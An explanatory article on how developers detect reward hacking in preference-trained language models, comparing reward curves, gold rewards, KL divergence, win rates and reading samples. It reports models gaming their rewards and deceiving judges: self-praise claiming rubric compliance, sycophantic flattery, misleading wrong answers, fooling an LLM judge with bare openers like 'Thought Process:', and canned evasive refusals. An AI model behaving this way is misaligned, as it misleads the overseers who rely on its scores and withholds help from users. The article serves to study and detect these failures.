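# What reading samples caught that reward curves and win rates missed in language-model training

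## How preference training works and what each signal measures

Preference training usually comes after a language model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. People or other language models compare the model's answers, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they like better.

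A training run produces far more text than anyone reads, so developers follow it mostly through averages. They plot the score that training maximizes, a second score from a more trusted judge, the distance the model has moved from its starting point, and the share of comparisons it wins. They can also read some of the outputs. Reading sometimes leads them to a different conclusion than the averages do, because a model can learn to raise its score without answering any better.

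### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers at OpenAI worked out much of the method on short texts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs, which makes the mathematics easier to follow. A labeler reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picks the better one. From tens of thousands of such choices the researchers trained a reward model: a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number r(x,y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Where the labeler preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training minimizes

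loss = −log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

averaged over all the comparisons. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so the difference between the two scores becomes an estimate of how likely the labeler was to choose y₁. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A lead of two points gives 88% and a loss of 0.13. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 3 has no meaning of its own. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and took the mean score of the human-written reference summaries.

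Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. An output together with its prompt and score is a rollout. The algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward answers that do well on

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the policy from before this stage. The coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. An answer ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference receives a penalty of 2.3β. The log term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

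Stiennon and colleagues write that the KL penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of output and keeps its text close to what the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty for coherence, since their labelers judged only style. When they removed it, their model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the reward still determines the direction. Ziegler and colleagues write that the policy that would maximize R exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). At β = 0.1, their setting for news summaries, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores half a point higher, this policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 148 times as often. Their actual runs fell short of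 this optimum, but the exponential explains how a slight quirk in a reward can become a frequent pattern in the policy's answers.

Many newer systems replace the trained reward model with an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

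### Exploits

Reward models and LLM judges measure quality only indirectly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. The bias term covers whatever the judge favors other than quality, such as length. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias term while the average true reward stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an older, stricter definition that requires the true objective to get worse. The broader definition also covers a policy that learns to boast but otherwise answers as well as before. Under that definition, an exploit, or reward hack, is a learned behavior that raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

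The types that recur in the literature are these:

- Copying: the policy lifts its answer from the prompt. The summarizers of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.
- Padding: the policy adds length that brings score but little information. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues left room for it. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.
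- Self-praise: the answer declares itself correct, complete or faithful to the instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that an LLM judge can give such answers high scores, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of themselves that fooled the judge.
- Flattery: the policy praises the user or takes the user's side. Anthropic gives "what a great question!" as an example, and treats it as part of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
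- Verbal tics: a word or phrase spreads through answers that have no need of it, like the goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).
- Degenerate text: the output stops being readable language and still scores well.
- Empty answers: the policy writes nothing, or next to nothing, and collects the reward anyway. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy that ended up replying with blank lines.
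- Convincing wrong answers: *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) separates the correctness of an answer from the rating people give it and from the reward used in training. In this exploit the ratings and the reward hold up or rise, and correctness does not.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) prints samples of hacked answers with short comments, and some of these answers are "overly cautious" rather than too long.

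### The five signals

An invented example shows how the signals differ. A user asks whether they can freeze cooked rice and how long it will keep. The policy replies that its answer is complete, accurate and covers everything the user asked, that freezing rice is fine, and that an airtight container works best. The reply leaves out how long the rice keeps. Suppose the rubric has two equally weighted criteria, one for each half of the question, and the judge adds 0.5 to any answer that contains self-praise. Wang and colleagues built this kind of bonus into a judge so that they could track the score with and without it.

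The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, averaged over the rollouts in a batch. The rice answer earns 0.5 for its content and 0.5 for its opening, for a total of 1.0, the same as a full answer without the boast. If the policy adopts the opening everywhere, the reward curve climbs just as it would if the policy had learned to answer both halves of the question, because the curve plots only the sum. In the self-praise runs of Wang and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising after onset, the step at which the exploit became established, while the score without the bonus flattened or fell. The average also loses information when responses reach the maximum score. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses received full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts.

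Training already computes the proxy reward, so reading it takes no extra work. Building it can be expensive. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on their comparisons. LLM judges have reduced that expense, and *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge cost of about $12 for 50 training steps on a small model.

The gold reward is a second, more trusted score that developers measure without training the policy on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold reward because human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. (Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better answers.) In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps, on test prompts unlike the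 training ones. Measuring the gold reward this way takes a second round of grading with a bigger model and produces an average over the test set at intervals.

A gold judge that ignores boasting gives the rice answer 0.5, while the proxy gives it 1.0. The gap is a warning, but it does not identify the behavior that caused it. If the gold judge also favors confident openings, both scores are 1.0 and there is no gap, so a gold reward cannot reveal an error it shares with the proxy. *Rubric Dropout* warns that its gold judge "is not ground truth".

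KL divergence averages the log ratio from the training objective over the policy's answers. It needs the reference model's probabilities, which a run with a KL penalty already computes. Suppose that the reference model opens one answer in a thousand with praise for itself, and that the policy now does so every time but otherwise writes as the reference would after such an opening. The divergence is then ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately let their models move 6 nats to write more vividly and 10 nats to write more cheerfully. The self-praise therefore produces about as much divergence as a style change that developers wanted, and KL divergence alone can't distinguish the two. If the reference model opened one answer in ten that way, the divergence would be only 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a policy can move far from the reference model without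 changing either reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers one model's answer to another's. Human win rates take a lot of work to collect. To compare each pair of summarizers, Ziegler and colleagues asked three people about each of 1,024 articles, for a total of 3,072 judgments. Each prompt counts only as a win or a loss, so the win rate doesn't record how strong the preference was or the reason for it. If the older model gave the same advice about rice without the boastful opening, and that opening sways the judge, the new model gains one win, just as it would have for a far better answer.

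A win rate also depends on the judge as much as on the models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes a padding case from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The problem remains with human judges. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labelers that trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting the peculiarities of their labeling.

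Sample inspection means that a person reads individual outputs, chosen at random or by score, rather than an average over them. A reader who knows the question can see in a few seconds that the rice answer contains boasting and omits the storage time. But reading takes human attention, so it covers very few outputs. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues generated two million samples in training, so someone who read a hundred would have seen one in 20,000. A sample that small gives a poor estimate of how common a behavior is and may miss a rare one. Reading the outputs with the highest proxy reward at a given step improves the chance of finding exploits that already raise that reward.

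Some exploits don't show in a single output, however carefully someone reads it. Wang and colleagues observe that one response may look fluent, and that the shortcut becomes visible only when a reader compares early and late checkpoints. Readers can also miss errors in subjects they don't know. If the rice answer had confidently given a wrong storage time, a reader who knew nothing about food safety would probably not have noticed.

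### Noticing, naming and explaining

Discovering an exploit usually takes separate steps, though accounts of training problems often treat it as one event. The steps are noticing that the outputs are odd, naming the behavior precisely enough to count it, and explaining it by showing that the reward caused it. The outputs alone are not enough for the last step.

OpenAI took several months to trace ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a training reward. Users had complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. The check found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found the cause by comparing training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets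 audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This is good evidence that the reward favored those words. The evidence that the habit then spread to other conversations is less direct, since it rests on mention rates that rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Researchers can reliably identify a behavior without knowing its cause. Ziegler and colleagues could measure copying exactly, but they offered two possible explanations for it. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but were not instructed to penalize copying. The second is that some labelers may have checked for copied sentences because that was a quick way to work. They note that the first explanation does not account for labelers' strong preference for copied sentences even over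 summaries written by people. More samples from the policy would not have shown which explanation was right, because the two differ over how the labelers worked.

The blank replies first showed up in the metrics. Response length dropped sharply around iteration 30 and KL divergence jumped, and the outputs showed what had happened. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The researchers had trained it on a dataset with ground-truth labels for every step. To find the cause, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained another reward model on the same dataset but replaced those labels with ones from its unsupervised model. The policy trained on the new reward did not collapse into trivial answers, which points to the original labels as the source of the exploit.

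## What developers found when they read their training outputs

Developers have described a handful of exploits in enough detail to compare the average scores with the text the model was writing. They discovered some of these exploits by reading the text and others by looking at a number.

### Summaries that copied their sources

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each kind of text, their main model learned from 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries. They retrained the reward model 19 times during training to keep it current with the policy's outputs. The model's win rates were high, with labelers preferring its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news.

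The researchers called these figures worrisome because GPT-2 was very unlikely to summarize better than people did. The model turned out to write hardly anything of its own. In one printed example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the summary consists of text copied from the news story. It reads well because a journalist wrote it, and only a reader with the article at hand can see that the model copied it.

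Ziegler and colleagues don't say who first noticed the copying, or when. They labeled outputs themselves throughout the project to check their models, but felt uneasy about reporting their own judgments and published only one set.

Copying is easy to count once someone suspects it, because a program can search the source for each sentence of a summary. The researchers used this method to get the rates of 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news. A model that learned to imitate human summaries before the same reinforcement learning copied only 6% and 30% of the time. The main model opened 77.6% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but did so for only 1.4% of articles that started with a label such as "Winner:". The researchers therefore called their models "smart copiers". They could not credit the reward model with this skill, since GPT-2 already skipped such openings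 before training.

The table compares the main model with the alternatives. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second. ROUGE automatically scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one.

| Source of the summaries | How often labelers preferred the main model | Average ROUGE | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | – | 11.2 / 28.7 | 26 / 29 |
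| GPT-2 before training | 96% / 91% | 10.6 / 20.6 | 6 / 6 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 97% / 80% | 11.9 / 31.1 | 8 / 19 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80% / 74% | 12.5 / 31.6 | 11 / 20 |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% / 40% | 11.8 / 31.6 | – |
| Human-written summaries | 96% / 84% | – | – |

The main model lost on both datasets to a simple rule that copies the first three sentences, a warning sign that the other win rates did not show. Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points and the choice of articles does not explain the losses. Training runs also vary, and on Reddit posts the main model even lost to one trained on half as many labels, but it lost to the rule on both datasets. The rule beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news. Because the rule requires no training,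 a developer could run this comparison before training a model and learn that these labelers favor copied text.

ROUGE scores also conflicted with the labelers' judgments. The main model scored below both plain imitation and the first three sentences on both datasets. But ROUGE measures resemblance to human summaries, which the researchers had deliberately not trained for, and a low score would not have revealed that the model was copying.

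Whether the copying was an exploit depends on what the reward was supposed to measure. The written instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and by that standard the policy got much better. The researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted how many made only statements the source supported. Sentences copied whole were usually accurate, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into false ones. Thirty is a small sample, but the gaps in the table's last column are too wide to be due to chance. Labelers who preferred the copying model's summary to a paraphrasing model's were often choosing the more truthful one.

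The argument that copying was an exploit rests on the labelers' preference for copied text over human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality the model was meant to learn. But the accuracy count does not include the human summaries. A Reddit user who sums up their own post can easily mention something the post left out, and the instructions told labelers to penalize that. Labelers may therefore have preferred copied sentences partly because they were following the instructions. Copying made this weak model more accurate, so it is a doubtful example of an exploit and a better example of researchers wanting rewriting but leaving it out of their instructions.

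### A reversed reward

The same project produced a failure that nobody would have needed to count. In the task of continuing a story in a positive and happy tone, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole training objective pays the policy for moving away from the reference model. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL term, and for that term the two reversals canceled. The result that Ziegler and colleagues describe fits an effective objective of

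−r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

This objective trains the policy to produce the answers that labelers would like least, while still writing natural language. Labelers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues give no curves for this run. A reward plotted with the faulty sign would have climbed as it does in a successful run, and KL divergence would have stayed moderate because the penalty still worked. The current policy's win rate against the starting model could have exposed the fault. When the researchers collected labels during training, they also had labelers compare outputs from these two models. If they did so in this run, the win rate must have collapsed.

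The researchers were asleep, so nobody stopped the run, and they discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the assembly line, so that a labeler could stop a training run that had gone wrong. This implies that labelers saw the outputs during the run. The labeling system, however, accepted only the number of the best of four continuations, so a labeler shown four explicit passages could pick one but could not report that something was badly wrong.

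In this case, the policy correctly followed a reversed reward rather than exploiting a weakness in anyone's judgment. Reading a single output would have revealed the bug, but no one who could stop the run looked at one until it was over.

### Stock phrases in a model trained to be harmless

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a language model's. The model compared two answers to a provocative prompt using a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers at Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

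Crowdworkers held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The new models rated as considerably more harmless than models trained on human feedback and only slightly less helpful.

The outputs showed that over-trained models became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added the same reassurance to most of their answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues give the example "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and explained why. It then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

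The reassurance probably became common because a kind sentence helps an answer under almost any of the principles and rarely counts against it. This is an inference, since Bai and colleagues don't trace the phrase to particular labels. It would also explain why comparing single answers gives little protection, since the reassurance looks polite in one reply and becomes a fault only when it appears in most of them.

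Bai and colleagues don't say who read the outputs or when they discovered the phrases. They also describe how common the phrases were, and whether the remedies worked, in words rather than counts. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers "seemed to improve behavior qualitatively". They found that drawing on all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one.

They also limited how confident the AI labels could be. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, and found that without this limit the policy learned more extreme responses. The limit could help because the loss function trains the reward model to score one answer 4.6 points above the other for a label of 99%, but only 0.41 points above it for a label of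 60%. With the smaller gap, the policy gains much less from taking a mildly preferred style to its extreme.

Another exploit in the same paper did show up in the ratings. An older type of model, trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, lost harmlessness points late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was giving canned refusals such as "I can't answer that" more often. In earlier work they had asked crowdworkers only to choose the less harmful answer, and a refusal is never harmful, so those labels probably rewarded evasion. For the new tests they told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The ratings could register evasiveness only after the researchers had recognized the problem and changed the instructions. The researchers gave crowdworkers no similar instruction about stock phrases.

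### Reading the rollouts that scored too well

Researchers can also use high rewards to choose which outputs to read. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, which concentrated on a few skills, the model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving. The reward spiked severely enough to make further training pointless.

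After these initial runs, the developers went back through the saved rollouts, picked out those with abnormally high rewards, and sorted them into recurring patterns. Selecting by score saved them from reading thousands of ordinary answers, but it can miss an exploit that earns only a small bonus, because the affected answers may be common without ever scoring high enough to be read.

Huang and colleagues turned the patterns into a new rubric for detecting reward hacking and used it in all later stages of training. Their framework lets such a criterion act as a veto, so a response that fails it loses the reward from every other criterion. An ordinary penalty is weaker because a policy that earns 0.5 points from an exploit and loses 0.2 to the penalty still gains 0.3, whereas a veto would leave it with no reward.

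They report that the new rubric prevented the spikes and let them train for longer, but they give no exploit rates from before or after the change. The finished model scored 5.2 points higher than its starting point on average across seven benchmarks. That gain came from the whole training method, so it can't be attributed to the rubric alone. A rubric built from observed failures covers only those failures, and the researchers list the precise mechanisms of reward hacking among their open questions.

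*OPD Before RL* gives a more recent example. During reinforcement learning, one of its models increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. To measure this, the researchers searched the training rollouts for words and phrases typical of such claims, then had a judge regrade the flagged answers, told to give no credit for a claim alone. The judge had to quote supporting text from the answer for each criterion about content, and a further check compared the quotations with the lines they came from. The regraded score kept the original rubric's weights, so any difference between the two scores comes from how the judge applied the criteria.

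This procedure gives researchers a rate they can track from step to step, rather than an impression. But the search only finds phrases on its list, so if the policy learns to boast in other words, those answers keep their original scores.

### When a number gave the alarm

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually visible failure. The researchers were training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with reference answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the reference and replied yes or no, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. During one run, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and KL divergence surged, neither of which happened in a healthy run. The policy that learned to reply with blank lines had shown the same two changes.

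The reward would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers tested the finished model on 5,000 new questions, the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the model had become very good at answering questions.

On the new questions, 94.26% of the model's replies were just "Thought Process:" and another 3% were just the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen such openers made up more than 99% of its replies. A reader would find the exploit in almost any random sample, so the advantage of the length curve was that it showed the problem without anyone having to read the outputs.

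The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse, though KL divergence was still useful as a measurement. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, so a response about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model lost only 0.1 in reward, while a "yes" from the judge added 1. The comparison is approximate because the run also rescaled its rewards.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same problem. They submitted ten meaningless responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, with rates above 50% for some combinations of response and question set. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges.

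Ordinary quality checks had not revealed the weakness. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (the measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). A judge can score this well and still accept a bare colon, because normal responses almost never look like that. Reinforcement learning exposed the weakness because it changes which answers the model being trained typically produces.

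The researchers think that large judges may solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, paying little attention to the response. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's acceptance rate for the ten responses on grade-school math fell from 87.6% to zero. They call this a partial validation of their explanation. On a set of general reasoning questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

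A more reliable fix was to train new judges on the exploit. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted the ten meaningless test phrases less than 1% of the time on average, and the smaller judge matched human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. None of the test phrases appeared in the added data, so the judges had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. The researchers knew what to add because they had read the collapsed model's outputs.

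Measuring length would have helped little in the earlier cases. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers compare only summaries within a narrow range of lengths, so copied and original summaries were about equally long. A sentence of reassurance makes an answer slightly longer, but so could added detail that makes the answer more thorough.

A falling score on a test of a different skill can also be a warning sign. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model in several stages, including a late round of reinforcement learning meant to make it more helpful and harmless. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a plot of reward hacking in which the reward rises while the model's coding score falls. Coding tests are useful here because a computer can check the solutions, so a persuasive style doesn't help. But the plot doesn't show how the model earned its reward, and training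 on one kind of task can also weaken another skill without any reward hacking. Reading the outputs that earned the rising reward could help distinguish the two explanations.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, disagreement between judges with and without the rubric signaled a problem. The researchers also had the judges rate answers from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality, and concluded that the rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual drift and loss of relevance. Separate ratings like these can partly replace reading the answers because they help narrow down a fault as well as detect it, but only if someone thought to include that fault in the list.

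### The limits of case reports

Developers can publish only the exploits that somebody found, so the published cases don't show how many went unnoticed. They also leave out the hours people spent reading outputs without finding anything. Case reports therefore can't establish how often reading catches an exploit, or whether it does so more often than watching a reward curve.

Many accounts also lack the curves needed for a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues describe the reversed reward in a single paragraph. Huang and colleagues mention reward spikes but don't plot them where they describe the defense. Bai and colleagues plot their crowdworker ratings in detail but don't connect the stock phrases to points on the plots, so readers can't check whether ratings were still rising when the phrases became common. Zhao and colleagues plot length and KL divergence for a collapsed run next to a healthy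 one, so the role of those two signals is clearer than in the other cases.

Published accounts also often leave out the order of events. Researchers write up an exploit after they understand it, and by then they care little whether the first hint was an odd sentence or a suspicious number, though knowing this would help others decide what to monitor. The accounts also favor failures that outsiders have already seen, such as ChatGPT's flattery under GPT-4o and its mentions of goblins, because a company has more reason to explain those than a problem it fixed before release.

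Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can over-train a model on purpose and record every signal along the way. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, printed summaries from policies they had deliberately over-trained.

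## What gold rewards and KL divergence show in experiments

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their summarization reward model, weakening the KL penalty to let some move further from the starting model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts.

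Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With further training, labelers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be worse. Human preference also peaked when the researchers optimized for ROUGE by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

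### The summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a Reddit post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics included "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a complaint about the damage to his fitness. In another summary, a landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair".

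Eight of the printed summaries follow nearly the same pattern. Somebody does something stubbornly, insistently or obsessively, despite a good reason not to. Three question marks follow, then the words "negatively effecting" and some part of the writer's life, then a misspelled "thoghtwise". Most end by swearing about the situation and begging for help. A reader can tell from one sample that the English has broken down, but needs a second to see that the policy is filling in a template.

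The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, which seems true of most of them. One exception is a post that its user summarized as being about a password left on a work computer and a replacement who now watches Netflix all day. The policy's summary described an employee who keeps postponing a replacement. A reader can catch that error only by comparing the policy's output with the post or the user's summary.

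KL divergence would also have revealed the problem with this policy. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so 250 nats comes to more than 5 nats per token. The policy's typical token was therefore over 180 times as likely as under the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 6 nats in total to make a model write more vividly. It is harder to find the point, much earlier in training, at which the summaries stopped improving, and Stiennon and colleagues needed human comparisons to find it.

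### Over-optimization with a synthetic gold reward

Gao and colleagues could follow the decline more closely because their gold reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters rather than from people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold model's predictions of what a person would prefer.

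The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers.

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence. A simple case explains why the square root is convenient. Suppose the proxy scores of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The policy that gains the most reward for a given KL divergence then raises the average score by s√2 × d, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. In the experiments, the proxy score did eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. The gold score followed different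 curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a score of zero. The coefficient α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d.

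The coefficients in these examples are invented to illustrate what this means for someone watching a run. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning example uses α = 1 and β = 0.4 and assumes that the proxy reward equals d.

| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
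|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.01 |

The gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and has lost nearly all of its gain by 148 nats. Between 9 and 36 nats, the proxy reward doubles while the gold reward barely changes. Stopping anywhere in that range loses little quality, but a developer who keeps training because the proxy is still rising can lose all of the improvement.

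Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its prediction held when they checked it at 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size of reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

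Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell in their experiments mainly because optimization produced text unlike anything the proxy had learned from. For instance, a reward model that has only seen cases where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward still rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy reward.

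#### What the KL penalty did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A plot of proxy reward against KL divergence therefore makes a run with the penalty look more efficient than one without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, so it doesn't establish that KL penalties are useless elsewhere.

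#### A riddle that the gold model got wrong

The same paper prints best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado. Out of 30,000, it was an explanation that a pothole lets water in and damages passing vehicles.

The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55. It correctly scored the tornado low, but it ranked the pothole above the sponge, an order that anyone who knows the riddle would reverse. One question is weak evidence about the average, and Gao and colleagues point out that gold scores on individual questions don't follow the smooth curves. Still, a person reading these three answers can find an error in the score that defined quality for the whole experiment. The experiment could not measure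 such errors because it treated the gold model as correct by definition.

#### Later versions of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted similar curves to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. These methods have no separate reward model, so they produce no proxy reward curve. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length to counter padding changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

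*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and finds that performance grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, a bigger budget no longer helps. More data helps only slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises √log M by less than 4%. The law fits the measurements closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance, and it held for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's answers by their reward. Because the formula levels off, it describes how much improvement a KL budget can buy rather than how bad the answers get beyond that.

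### Why distance does not give direction

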